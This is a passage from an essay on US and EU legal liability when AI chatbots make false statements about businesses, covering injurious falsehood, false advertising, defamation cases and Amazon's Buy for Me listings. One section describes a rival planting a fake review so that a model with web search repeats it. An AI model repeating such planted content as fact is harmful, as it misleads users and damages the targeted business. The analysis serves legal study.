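Another defence of the rule is that businesses can arrange their own protection more cheaply than courts can provide it. The supertanker charterers could negotiate over repairs before signing. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, extended the argument to parties with no contract between them in *Barber Lines A/S v. M/V Donau Maru* (1985). A ship had spilled oil in Boston Harbor, forcing another ship to unload at a different pier at extra cost. Breyer suggested that the second ship's owner could have a contract with the dock promising compensation if the berth became inaccessible. The dock, which had oil on its pier, could then claim that money from the polluter as part of a single lawsuit.

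The vendor has no such route. Only the user, who receives the erroneous description, has a contract with the developer, and OpenAI's terms cap a free user's claim at $100. A reader who believes statement C and buys a different program may have no provable loss. The vendor could ask the developer for a contract that promises accurate descriptions, but a small software company has little to offer in return.

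Insurance is the other form of self-protection. Breyer cited estimates from the 1970s and 1980s that accident victims received 28 to 44 cents of every dollar defendants paid through the tort system, while people who insured themselves got back at least 55 to 66 cents of every dollar they paid in premiums. If the vendor could buy insurance against false AI statements, it would probably cover a $5,000 loss more cheaply than a lawsuit would.

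Standard policies are unlikely to help, however. Business interruption insurance usually pays only when another insured event, such as a fire, causes the interruption, as Bussani, Palmer and Parisi explain in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss*. An insurer could design a policy for misdescriptions, but would find lost sales as hard to count as a court would. The vendor would also be paying premiums for the developer's mistakes, which would give the developer no reason to make fewer of them.

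The California court answered this complaint about incentives. Cuéllar pointed out that the gas company was "not getting off scot-free", since some 50,000 people had sued it for property damage. It had also spent about $450 million on remedial measures and agreed to a $120 million settlement with local authorities. Claims for physical damage already gave it a strong reason to maintain its wells. A false feature list causes no property damage or illness, so a developer that is immune from claims for financial loss may face no negligence claim over it from anyone. This is the best argument for treating misdescriptions differently from industrial accidents.

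### When a rival gains what the vendor loses

William Bishop's 1982 article *Economic Loss in Tort* defends the rule on the ground that a shop's lost customer is often another shop's gain, whereas a warehouse destroyed by fire is a loss to society. This defence does not depend on there being many claimants. *La doctrina del daño puramente* (2013), a post on a Spanish commercial law blog, applies it to the Manhattan street closure, in which a delicatessen lost business but suffered no physical damage. If its regulars bought lunch a few blocks away, most of the deli's loss was another deli's profit. Making the building's owner pay for the whole loss would overstate the harm and could lead to excessive precautions.

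Statement C works similarly. Suppose 80 of the 100 people it scares away from the accounting software buy a rival's program and the other 20 buy nothing. At $50 profit per sale, the vendor loses $5,000 and its rivals gain $4,000, so businesses as a group lose $1,000. The buyers also lose, because they would have preferred the vendor's software if they had known the truth.

With statement A, by contrast, the vendor spends $3,000 a month on support tickets, payment fees and refund handling, and no rival receives that money. It pays for work that would have been unnecessary if the model had described the product correctly. The card company may make a small profit on its fees, but that hardly changes the result.

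| | Statement A, each month | Statement C |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's loss | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Rivals' gain | $0 | $4,000 |
| Net loss to businesses | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Further loss to buyers | Time spent on a product they then return | A worse match, or no software at all |

The smaller private loss is therefore the larger social loss, three times the size of the other even before counting harm to the buyers. A rule that treats the two alike will get at least one of them wrong. If statement C costs its 100 buyers an average of $10 each, the total harm to society is $2,000. A developer that expected to pay the vendor's full $5,000 would have reason to spend up to $5,000 to prevent it. A developer that expects to pay nothing has no financial reason, as far as this vendor is concerned, to spend even $50. Bishop's point is a good argument for awarding less than the vendor's lost profit, but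 it doesn't justify awarding nothing.

For statement A, it doesn't support the rule. Damages of $3,000 a month would roughly match the waste and, if anything, be too low, because they leave out the buyers' time.

Bussani and colleagues propose a version of the rule that follows this logic. A claimant could not recover "a purely private economic loss" but could recover a loss to society. Applied strictly, this would mean the vendor recovers $3,000 for each month of statement A and $1,000 for statement C. A court could hardly calculate the second figure, because it would have to find out where 100 unknown people shopped instead. Compensating the vendor's extra expenses but not its lost sales would be a workable approximation.

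Some courts have done something close to this. A footnote in *People Express* collects examples, including a 1971 Ontario decision in which a manufacturer recovered the wages it paid idle workers after a power failure, but not its lost profits. Most American judges do not draw the distinction. In the Boston Harbor case, the second ship claimed only for extra labour, fuel, transport and docking. Breyer acknowledged that such expenses are typically easier to prove than lost profits, but he refused them because earlier decisions had treated both kinds of loss the same way. A claim for the vendor's cost of handling support tickets would meet the same objection, even though the economic case for compensating that cost is much stronger than for lost sales.

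Bishop's argument has weaknesses even for statement C. It works best when rivals can serve the extra customers at little additional cost, which is true of software but less true of restaurants or solar installers. It also leaves out the effect on investment. A company spends money on making bank imports reliable because it expects to attract customers. If those customers keep reading in a model's answers that the imports fail, the company earns less from the improvement and has less reason to make the next one. The vendor may also start paying for advertisements to rebut the rumour, and that spending is a real cost rather than a transfer. Finally, the vendor is still out $4,000, even if its competitors have gained that amount.

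The economist Mario Rizzo, replying in *The Economic Loss Problem* (1982), called Bishop's article important but complained that its many qualifications could make its main argument very unclear. Judges have mostly relied on the fear of endless claims.

### Product liability and the revised EU directive

Strict product liability would appeal to the vendor because it does not require proof of carelessness. But even if a court treated a shopping assistant as a product, like Jeppesen's aeronautical chart, the vendor would gain little. US product liability can protect bystanders who never bought the product, but mainly against physical harm, and the vendor has suffered none. Blackmun warned against using product liability for downstream financial losses. He wrote that because a manufacturer's duty extends to the public generally, foreseeability is "an inadequate brake" on the number of claims.

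European law reaches the same result by statute. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), adopted in October 2024, expressly counts software as a product, and its recitals mention AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, so a vendor that is a company has no claim of its own. A self-employed software maker can claim, but not for lost sales alone. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property other than the defective product itself, unless the owner uses that property exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used professionally. Someone who suffers one of these kinds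 of damage can also recover the income lost as a result, but the recitals list pure economic loss as a type of damage that does not trigger liability.

If a defective AI assistant deletes a family's photographs, the family could have a claim under the directive, but a company could not use the directive if the assistant deleted its accounts. If the assistant merely tells people that a vendor's accounting software deletes accounts, neither the vendor nor the people who avoid the software have suffered any of the kinds of damage the directive lists.

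The status of a chatbot's answer is less clear. According to the recitals, information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the old directive in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper's health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer would argue that a chatbot's false answer is likewise only information, while an injured user would argue that the software that generated it was defective. The outcome matters to a user who is poisoned after a chatbot misidentifies a mushroom, but the vendor cannot recover its lost sales either way.

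Member states can't extend strict liability under the directive to lost sales, because they may depart from its common standard only where it says so. The directive does leave their other liability rules in place, and German law separately protects business interests. In the United States, too, the economic loss rule has always had exceptions. Breyer's list includes defamation and injurious falsehood, two torts that compensate businesses for the financial effects of false statements. Both generally require more than the foreseeable loss and lack of care on which the vendor hoped to base a negligence claim.

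## Injurious falsehood and false advertising

Injurious falsehood, also called trade libel or product disparagement, compensates people for money they lose through false statements about their goods or business. A vendor can base its claim on customers' reliance on the statement, whereas a claim for negligent misrepresentation would require the vendor to have relied on it.

Section 623A of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts* (1977) sets out the elements of injurious falsehood. The defendant must publish a false statement to someone other than the claimant, so an answer to a single user counts. The defendant must intend the statement to cost the claimant money, or should recognise that it probably will, and must also know that the statement is false or recklessly disregard whether it is. The claimant has to prove that the statement is false and that they actually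 lost money.

Some examples in the commentary resemble chatbot mistakes. In one, somebody knowingly tells a customer that a timber importer doesn't deal in mahogany, and the customer buys the wood elsewhere. A model that denies a feature the accounting software has would cause the same kind of loss. A false statement can qualify even if it sounds flattering. In another example, an employer tells the tax authorities that it paid a man $10,000 when it paid him $5,000, and he has to defend himself against a charge of tax evasion. Statement A, the invented payroll feature, could therefore qualify although it makes the software sound better than it is. Statement B, the invented fine for a data leak, accuses the company itself of misconduct and falls mainly under defamation.

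### What the developer has to know

Carelessness alone does not make a speaker liable for injurious falsehood. The American Law Institute gives the example of a cigarette company that broadcasts a weekly ranking of the ten most popular songs and leaves out some that belong there. The songs' publisher loses customers as a result. The company is not liable, even though a diligent check would have revealed the mistake, because it honestly believed that its ranking was correct and that it had checked enough. A developer whose model wrongly leaves the vendor out of a list of popular accounting programs is in much the same position.

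Knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth is also called actual malice, although it has nothing to do with spite. *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984) shows how hard actual malice is to prove in a dispute about a product. In 1970, *Consumer Reports* reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". The trial judge found that the sound moved only along the wall between the two speakers. The engineer responsible for the review insisted that he had meant this, but the judge did not believe him and concluded that he had known the sentence was false.

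The US Supreme Court disagreed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a poor choice of words, followed by a refusal to admit the mistake, did not show that the engineer knew he was wrong at the time. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution requires actual malice in a case about product criticism, and Section 623A requires the same state of mind anyway.

The engineer in *Bose* had at least listened to the loudspeaker, but nobody at an AI developer reads a model's sentence about bank imports before the user does. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a publisher is reckless only if it in fact had serious doubts about the truth of what it published. A developer knows that its model makes mistakes, but not which sentences contain them. If tests show that 3% of the model's product descriptions are false, the developer has good reason to think that any particular description is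 true.

The vendor has a stronger case if the errors are concentrated in one kind of answer. If a developer's own tests found that 40% of answers about small companies' features were wrong, and it released the model anyway, it would struggle to deny having had serious doubts about those answers. Under the commentary to section 623A, a publisher is also at fault if he presents a claim as better founded than he knows it to be. A chatbot that states flatly that bank imports corrupt records, without having opened a page about the software, arguably implies a basis it lacks. The developer would answer that it warns users in its disclaimer not to assume one.

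States also differ on the degree of fault required. According to the Utah Courts' *MUJI Injurious Falsehood Instructions* (2018), Utah's standard is higher than actual malice, while some other states accept ill will, at least when the claimant is a private figure. Ill will is no easier to prove when the falsehood comes from a model's statistical error.

A computer produced a false statement of this kind as early as 1973, in the events behind *Annbar Associates v. American Express Co* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1978). An American Express subsidiary that ran a telephone booking service for hotels cut off the Muehlebach Hotel in Kansas City over unpaid invoices. A new version of the booking program showed "not available" both for hotels that had closed off their rooms and for hotels that had left the system. A witness for the company attributed any such change to an oversight. When the hotel's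 staff made 17 test calls for nights with empty rooms, operators told them nine times that it was "sold out" or "booked".

A jury awarded the hotel $25,000, plus $100,000 in punitive damages from each of two defendants. The appeals court reversed the judgment because the instructions had let the jury find liability without deciding whether the defendants knew the message was false or were reckless about it. A vendor suing over a misdescription would face the same question about the developer.

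Notifying the developer of the error makes it much easier for the vendor to show that the developer knew the description was false. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn on the job. In *Brian Wandersee and Advanced Cleaning Technologies Inc v BP*, the Missouri Supreme Court upheld an award of $605,350 over an allegation of theft that BP knew to be false. If an employee of the developer reads the vendor's complaint and checks it, the developer can't plead ignorance when the model later gives the same answer.

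A vendor's bare denial may not be enough, since companies often dispute true criticism. The vendor should attach evidence the developer can check quickly, such as the help page that lists the software's tax features. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), a newspaper had chosen not to listen to a tape that could have tested its main witness's story. The Supreme Court treated this purposeful avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. A developer that doesn't read complaints risks the same finding.

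The developer still has a defence if it tried to fix the answer and failed, because an unsuccessful repair is not reckless. Correcting a model is harder than deleting a sentence from a newspaper, since the model may produce the claim again in different words. The vendor would need to show that the developer did nothing, or knew that its repair hadn't worked.

### Proving that customers stayed away

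Traditionally, a claimant had to name the customers it had lost. The Restatement relaxes this requirement when a falsehood has spread so widely that nobody can identify those customers. The claimant may then prove its loss with circumstantial evidence, provided the evidence rules out other causes.

The Muehlebach's manager calculated the hotel's lost profit in two ways. He first attributed the whole drop in bookings since the previous year to the false messages, which came to 12,830 room nights and about $200,000 in profit. The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected that calculation as too speculative. He also used a printout of the booking computer's transactions, which showed that callers had asked about or tried to book 823 room nights, and put the lost profit on those rooms at $16,297.

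A chatbot developer's nearest equivalent to the printout is its record of conversations. The vendor can't see those records before it sues, yet a federal complaint must state its financial losses specifically. Judges can order disclosure later, as in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, where the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. But a vendor with a $5,000 loss can hardly pay lawyers to search through that many.

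Even complete records would show only who received the false answer. Many of the Muehlebach's callers had been trying to book a room there, but someone who asks a chatbot to compare six accounting programs might not have chosen the vendor's even if the answer had been correct. The losses from statement A are easier to prove because the customers contact the vendor. The vendor receives 150 support tickets a month, some of which probably mention the chatbot, and has a record of every refund.

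### False advertising without intent

The Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, also gives businesses a claim for false advertising. Under section 43(a)(1)(B), a company is liable if it misrepresents the nature, characteristics or qualities of its own or another person's goods "in commercial advertising or promotion". The claimant must show that the statement was false or misleading, that it tended to deceive a substantial part of its audience about something that matters to buyers, and that it caused or was likely to cause harm.

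An honest mistake in an advertisement is enough for liability, and the claimant does not have to prove intent, recklessness or even carelessness. The court can order an injunction, damages for the claimant's loss or payment of the advertiser's profits, and it may consider the advertiser's state of mind when it sets the remedy.

*Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) settled who may sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act. Static Control made chips that other companies used to refurbish Lexmark's toner cartridges, and it alleged that Lexmark had told those companies the chips were illegal. The Supreme Court unanimously let Static Control sue, even though the two firms did not compete directly. A plaintiff must show an injury to a commercial interest in reputation or sales, so a deceived consumer cannot sue under the Act. The injury must also flow directly from the deception, which ordinarily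 means that deceived customers withheld their business from the plaintiff.

Statement C fits this test well, since 100 people believed a false claim about bank imports and took their business elsewhere. Statement A fits less easily because the deceived customers bought the vendor's product, though they later asked for refunds. The vendor could still argue that disappointed buyers now think less of it. Competitors whose software does file payroll taxes have a more straightforward claim, because they lost customers over a feature the vendor's product doesn't have.

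The statement must also be one of fact. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2023), a security program labelled a rival's program a threat. The trial court treated the labels as opinions and dismissed the case. The Ninth Circuit revived it by two votes to one, holding that customers would take "malicious" and "threat" as checkable claims when a security company applied them to software. It treated the vaguer "potentially unwanted program" as an opinion. By that standard, a model's claim that accounting software corrupts records is a statement of fact, while its description of the software as clumsy is an opinion.

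Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes had rewritten its detection criteria to catch Enigma's program, which is very different from a hallucination. But a false advertising claim doesn't depend on intent, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that its model's error was accidental. Its best defence is usually that the model was not advertising anything.

### When an assistant becomes a promoter

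Many courts start from a test in *Gordon & Breach v. American Institute of Physics* (1994). A statement counts as advertising or promotion if it is commercial speech, aims to persuade customers to buy the defendant's goods or services, and reaches enough of the relevant buyers. The original test also required the parties to be competitors, but *Lexmark* undermined that requirement. In *Gordon & Breach*, two physics organisations had published a survey that ranked journals by cost, with Gordon & Breach's near the bottom. The court protected the articles but allowed a claim over their later use as sales material, such as handing copies to librarians.

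A chatbot funded by subscriptions is closer to the magazine. Its developer wants to make a profit, but so do newspapers. Advertisements beside the answers don't obviously change this. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said that they would not influence the answers. If that is true, the answers themselves are still not advertising.

Accepting payment for a favourable description is legally riskier. In *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), NutriSearch published a guide to nutritional supplements and presented it as independent. Ariix, a supplement company, alleged that NutriSearch had rigged the ratings in favour of a rival that paid it. The Ninth Circuit held that the guide could be commercial speech, but left the trial court to consider whether its purpose was to sell NutriSearch's own goods or services.

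Commissions raise the same problem. Suppose a developer earns $15 whenever a user of its assistant buys a particular accounting program, and the assistant falsely writes that a rival vendor's software corrupts records. The false sentence helps make a sale that earns the developer money. The rival vendor need not prove an intent to deceive, but it must show a purpose to sell. The developer could reasonably deny that purpose if it kept commissions entirely separate from its recommendations. Its denial would be weaker if it sold accounting software itself, as Malwarebytes sold security software.

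An assistant that completes purchases goes furthest because it both proposes a transaction and carries it out. Developers are still changing these features. On March 4, 2026, OpenAI removed Instant Checkout, which let people buy from retailers inside ChatGPT, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.

Privacy is an obstacle here too, because advertising has to reach a reasonable share of the relevant buyers, and one answer to one person probably doesn't. The vendor would have to show that many users received much the same false claim. It wouldn't have this difficulty if the claim appeared on a public product page.

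### Amazon's listings of other shops' goods

Amazon's Shop Direct, which began in February 2025, displays products from other shops' websites in Amazon's search results and sends shoppers to those websites. Buy for Me followed in April and keeps the shopper on Amazon. After the shopper confirms an order, an AI agent fills in the checkout form on the other shop's website. That shop handles delivery, returns and complaints. In its launch announcement, Amazon wrote that brands "have the choice if they want to participate".

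Some shops discovered the programme through the orders they received. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that 'Buy For Me' is featuring their products* (2026) describes Angie Chua, who founded the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio in 2016 and had always avoided selling on Amazon. In late December 2025 she noticed orders from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Several were for products that had sold out or that she no longer offered, and she had to cancel orders and issue refunds. One listing for a vinyl sticker showed a pair of pants, which she has never sold. Amazon denied generating AI images of brands' products, and the picture's origin remains unclear. Even after Amazon told her it had removed the listings, fragments with jumbled titles remained, and she worried that they would draw searchers away from her own site.

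*Amazon AI tool blindsides merchants by offering products without their knowledge* (The Star, 2026) reports that Sarah Burzio of Hitchcock Paper in Virginia was at first glad of the extra Christmas orders, but then customers started to complain. One expected a softball-sized stress ball, which Burzio doesn't sell, and received the smaller one she does. People demanded refunds from her, although she had filled the orders exactly as she received them. An Amazon representative asked for her seller account number, which she didn't have, and suggested that she pay $39 a month for an account with seller support.

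The artist Sammy Gorin found that Amazon let her buy one of her own products from the password-protected wholesale section of her website. Amanda Stewart, who sells children's clothes as Mochi Kids, found her catalogue of 4,000 products on Amazon and had to reassure a supplier that forbids sales there. Morton's *Amazon's "Buy For Me" Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* quotes an anonymous merchant who reported that customers disputed the card payment on 28% of the Amazon orders. The merchant estimated the total exposure at less than $10,000.

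Chua set up a survey for other shops. It had 145 responses when Modern Retail published its article on January 6, 2026, and The Star reported 187 other merchants at about the same time. The respondents had heard her appeal and believed Amazon had listed their products without consent. Their responses show that her experience was not unique, but they can't be used to estimate what share of the more than 500,000 items Buy for Me offered by then were listed incorrectly.

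Amazon replied that it was testing both programmes, that they brought businesses new customers, and that feedback had been positive. Any business could opt out by email. Its spokesperson did not explain why Amazon had enrolled sellers without telling them. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's AI agents spark backlash from retailers after listing their products* (2026) adds that Amazon took no commission on Buy for Me orders and said it used AI to check prices, descriptions and stock. Amazon's guidance for merchants, which Morton reproduces, warned that it might modify their titles and descriptions. At least one jewellery artist who asked on a Saturday for her products to be removed found them gone by Tuesday.

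Amazon has since expanded the programme, announcing in March 2026 that Shop Direct included over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants, who could now supply their own product data. Merchants who did not want to take part still had to opt out. *Amazon Offers Merchants New Connection to Alexa for Shopping* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the company extended Shop Direct in November to help merchants connect with its shopping assistant. *Amazon Shop Direct* (Schock, 2026) describes the new portal as free and limited to US customers for now. Chua had consulted an intellectual property lawyer in January, but no merchant appears to have sued Amazon over the listings.

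A false advertising claim against Amazon would have avoided the main obstacle facing claims against chatbots, because a public product page with a price and a purchase button is promotion by almost any definition. Amazon could respond that it earned no commission, and Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) reports that an executive declined to discuss plans for making money from Shop Direct. But she also said Amazon wanted to be the place where people start shopping, and a company can promote its own service without charging for each sale.

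The merchants' injuries would have been harder to bring under *Lexmark*. Burzio's customers bought from her because of the inaccurate listing, so she would have had to rely on damage to her reputation. Losing search traffic is closer to the usual injury, but Chua only feared it. An injurious falsehood claim looks even weaker, because nothing in these accounts suggests that Amazon knew a particular listing was wrong before the merchant complained, and it generally took the listing down after the complaint. The amounts were also small. Stewart had received about 16 orders, and a federal lawsuit would have cost far more than they were worth.

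### The two accounting statements

The accounting vendor's chances depend mostly on whether it has given notice and whether the assistant was promoting something.

| Statement | Injurious falsehood | False advertising |
|---|---|---|
| A, before notice | Fails because the developer didn't know | Possible only if the answer was promotion, and refund costs are an awkward fit |
| A, after notice | Up to $3,000 a month if the developer ignores good evidence | The same, since notice is not an element |
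| C, before notice | Fails because the developer didn't know | Up to $5,000 if the answer was promotion |
| C, after notice | Only sales lost after the notice, if the vendor can prove them | The same as before notice |

Suppose the false payroll answer circulates for six months before the vendor complains and two months afterwards. It costs the vendor $24,000, but injurious falsehood could cover only the $6,000 lost after the complaint. If the vendor learns about statement C after 80 of the 100 buyers have gone, it could recover at most $1,000 for the other 20. A false advertising claim can also cover earlier losses, but it probably doesn't apply to an ordinary answer from a subscription chatbot. For most misdescriptions today, then, neither claim covers what the vendor loses before it complains.

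### A rival behind the model's mistake

Sometimes a third party deliberately causes a model's error. A competitor could publish a fake review saying that the vendor's software corrupts bank imports, and a model with web search might repeat it. The competitor knows the review is false, which satisfies the fault element of injurious falsehood. If it wrote the page for chatbots to find, it would also struggle to argue that the repetition was unforeseeable.

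*Montway v. Nexus*, decided by a federal court in Illinois on June 2, 2026, suggests that false advertising law may also reach such schemes. Montway and SGT, which arrange car transport, allege that their competitor Nexus placed links to their websites on disreputable pages, using link text such as "online casino", so that Google would treat their sites as less trustworthy and rank them lower. The judge refused to dismiss the false advertising claim. Courts in that region normally limit the Lanham Act to traditional advertising methods, but the judge considered the links an innovation in communications media and compared them to negative advertising.

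The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet criticises this reasoning in *court allows TM and false advertising claims against "toxic backlink" SEO disparagement* (2026). The judge relied partly on the claimants' own spending on online advertising, which doesn't show that Nexus was advertising. Tushnet also points out that the alleged harm is purely algorithmic, since it doesn't depend on any customer looking at the links. The ruling only allows the case to continue, and Nexus may still win.

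A planted product review would make a stronger case in one respect, because the model passes the false claim on to potential buyers, who act on it. The developer's position would hardly change, because it honestly repeated what it found. It may also argue that Section 230 protects it when the falsehood came from someone else's page. Notice would matter again if the vendor could show the developer that the review was fake.

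But the vendor has to find the competitor first. If the answer cites the review, the vendor can investigate the web page and ask a court to help identify its author. If the model absorbed the claim during training, the answer may not show where the claim came from.

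## Defamation suits over AI statements in North America

A vendor can often prove defamation more easily than injurious falsehood, because carelessness can be enough for liability and courts sometimes presume the statement did harm.

But defamation protects the reputation of a person or company, not of a product. If a model writes that the accounting vendor's software lacks a feature, readers may buy something else without thinking worse of the vendor. American courts generally treat a false statement about a product as defamation of its maker only if it also implies that the maker is dishonest or unfit to do business with. Statement C, that the software corrupts records when it imports bank statements, describes only a defect. If the model added that the vendor had hidden the problem from customers for two years, that would be an accusation of deceit, and the vendor could sue for defamation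 as well.

Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements of defamation in Delaware. The statement must be defamatory, reach a third party, refer to the claimant and cause injury, and the third party must understand its defamatory meaning. Lawyers call the second element publication, although telling one person is enough, as with injurious falsehood. The claimant must also show that the defendant was at fault, and the degree of fault required depends on who the claimant is.

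### Public figures, private companies and a false bankruptcy report

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a public official who sues for defamation must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Injurious falsehood requires the same proof of knowledge or recklessness. The Court later extended the actual malice requirement to public figures, such as celebrities and people who take a prominent part in a public controversy. Both groups must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases.

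*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) set a lower standard for private claimants. An anti-communist magazine had falsely called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a communist and implied that he had a criminal record. The Court considered him a private figure and allowed states to make publishers liable to private people for negligence, but not without fault. A claimant who proves only negligence can recover only for actual injury, which includes damage to reputation and distress as well as lost money. Presumed damages, which a jury can award without evidence of loss, and punitive damages both require actual malice.

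A company doesn't usually become a public figure just by advertising and selling its products, though courts differ on when a company qualifies as one. A small accounting software company would probably count as a private figure.

The Court relaxed the limits on damages in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), which involved an error like many that chatbots make. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-reporting agency, told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. One of the contractor's former employees had filed, and a 17-year-old student whom the agency paid to read court records had attributed the filing to the contractor. The contractor heard about the report from its bank. Dun & Bradstreet sent the five subscribers a correction but refused to tell the contractor who they were.

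A jury awarded the contractor $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court let the award stand by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned in the lead opinion that a confidential credit report to five subscribers was not a matter of public concern, so the Constitution did not require proof of actual malice, even for presumed and punitive damages.

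| Claimant and subject | Fault needed for proven harm | Fault needed for presumed or punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Public figure | Actual malice | Actual malice |
| Private claimant, matter of public concern | At least negligence | Actual malice |
| Private claimant, private matter | Usually negligence | Constitution does not require actual malice |

These are constitutional minimums, and a state can demand more.

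A chatbot's answer to one person closely resembles Dun & Bradstreet's report. The small audience is an obstacle to a false advertising claim, but it may help the vendor in a defamation suit. An AI Overview that Google shows to anyone who searches for a company is closer to a newspaper article. The subject matters too, and a court could decide that a leak of customer data is of public concern even if the model's statement about it reached only one person.

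### The journalist who didn't believe ChatGPT

The first American court to decide an AI defamation case on the evidence ruled for the developer. The plaintiff, Mark Walters, hosts two national radio programmes about gun rights. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group both men had ties to. The summary included an invented accusation that Walters had embezzled money from the foundation. Riehl was suspicious from the start, partly because the lawsuit was newer than ChatGPT's training text, and within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

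Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The legal scholar Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds.

The court first held that the answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that it might. Riehl himself did not believe the accusation.

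Walters also failed to prove fault. The court treated him as a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that his large radio audience gave him a way to answer false statements. The court held that he had not shown even negligence. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut an expert who described OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination as industry-leading.

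Walters mainly argued that OpenAI had been negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew that ChatGPT would produce falsehoods. The court replied that this would amount to strict liability. Even if OpenAI halved ChatGPT's error rate every year, it would still know that some answers were false, so under Walters's theory it would be as liable for each remaining error in the tenth year as in the first. It could avoid liability only by shutting ChatGPT down. Newspapers also know that they will print some mistakes, but that knowledge doesn't make every mistake negligent.

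Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He conceded at his deposition that the statement had caused him no loss. Georgia law barred punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Both punitive and presumed damages would also have required proof of actual malice, since the supposed embezzlement was a matter of public concern.

Goldman considers the suit too weak to show much about how stronger ones would fare, and he doubts parts of the court's reasoning. If courts measure care by industry practice, OpenAI largely sets its own standard, while a smaller developer may be unable to afford the same precautions. If OpenAI's warnings are enough to defeat a claim, hardly anyone will be able to sue over a hallucination.

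A claimant could still win under the negligence ruling by identifying a particular precaution that the developer should have taken. The law professor Eugene Volokh recommends an analogy with defective product design in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. In many states, someone injured by a badly designed machine must show that the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design. A vendor could similarly argue that the developer should have made its model consult a source before accusing a company of a crime.

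### Whether a warning is enough

*Walters* is a weak precedent for disclaimers because Riehl had doubts and would probably have checked the answer without one. Google has since relied on its disclaimers in a suit brought in federal court in Illinois by James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, over AI Overviews that described him as a convicted murderer. In a January reply brief, Google argued that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts because of the disclaimers, according to Mealey's in *Google* (2026).

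This argument goes too far, because people do believe AI Overviews. Google puts them above its ordinary search results because people find them useful, and they would not be useful if nobody believed them. Volokh has also argued, in a post collected in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk that it is wrong. Suppose a homeowner who thinks AI Overviews are right nine times out of ten reads that the state is suing a solar installer for tricking its customers. A 90% chance that this is true is enough reason to call a different installer. The same post quotes a warning that "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful", because users come to trust them.

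No judge has yet settled the question for readers like her. In September 2026, Thomas Durkin, the federal judge in Keene's case, refused to dismiss the entire suit. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he treated it as a disputed fact whether any disclaimer had appeared.

Adams took a similar approach in Delaware in July, in a suit against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker. Google asked her to take notice of its warnings, but she declined because nothing before the court established what they said or which readers had seen them. She distinguished *Walters* because the court there had ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence. Delaware law also does not require anyone to have believed the statement.

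### What prior complaints did for Starbuck and Keene

Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements he says its AI products made between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include accusations of rape and claims that he was convicted of assault and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. He alleges that all the statements are invented, and Google did not argue that any were true.

Google argued that Starbuck had failed to show publication. It told the court that he had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and that his suit "fails to name a single person who was actually misled", according to Reuters (Brittain, 2025). Starbuck alleged that two people had approached him about false claims they had received from Google's AI, but he did not name them. He also alleged that the AI had produced a figure of 2,843,917 for the number of users who had received false statements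 about him.

Language models ordinarily have no access to records of other people's conversations, so the figure of 2.8 million users was probably invented too. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he described as a habitual liar. Adams still accepted the figure for the time being, because Google's AI might have kept such records and reported them correctly, and she inferred that some of those users had received the 22 statements. She acknowledged that this might be hard to prove.

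Both sides agreed, for the purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure who must prove actual malice. This made his complaints to Google important. He first complained publicly in December 2023 about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote to him that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. His letters of July 31 and August 12, 2025 reached Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared.

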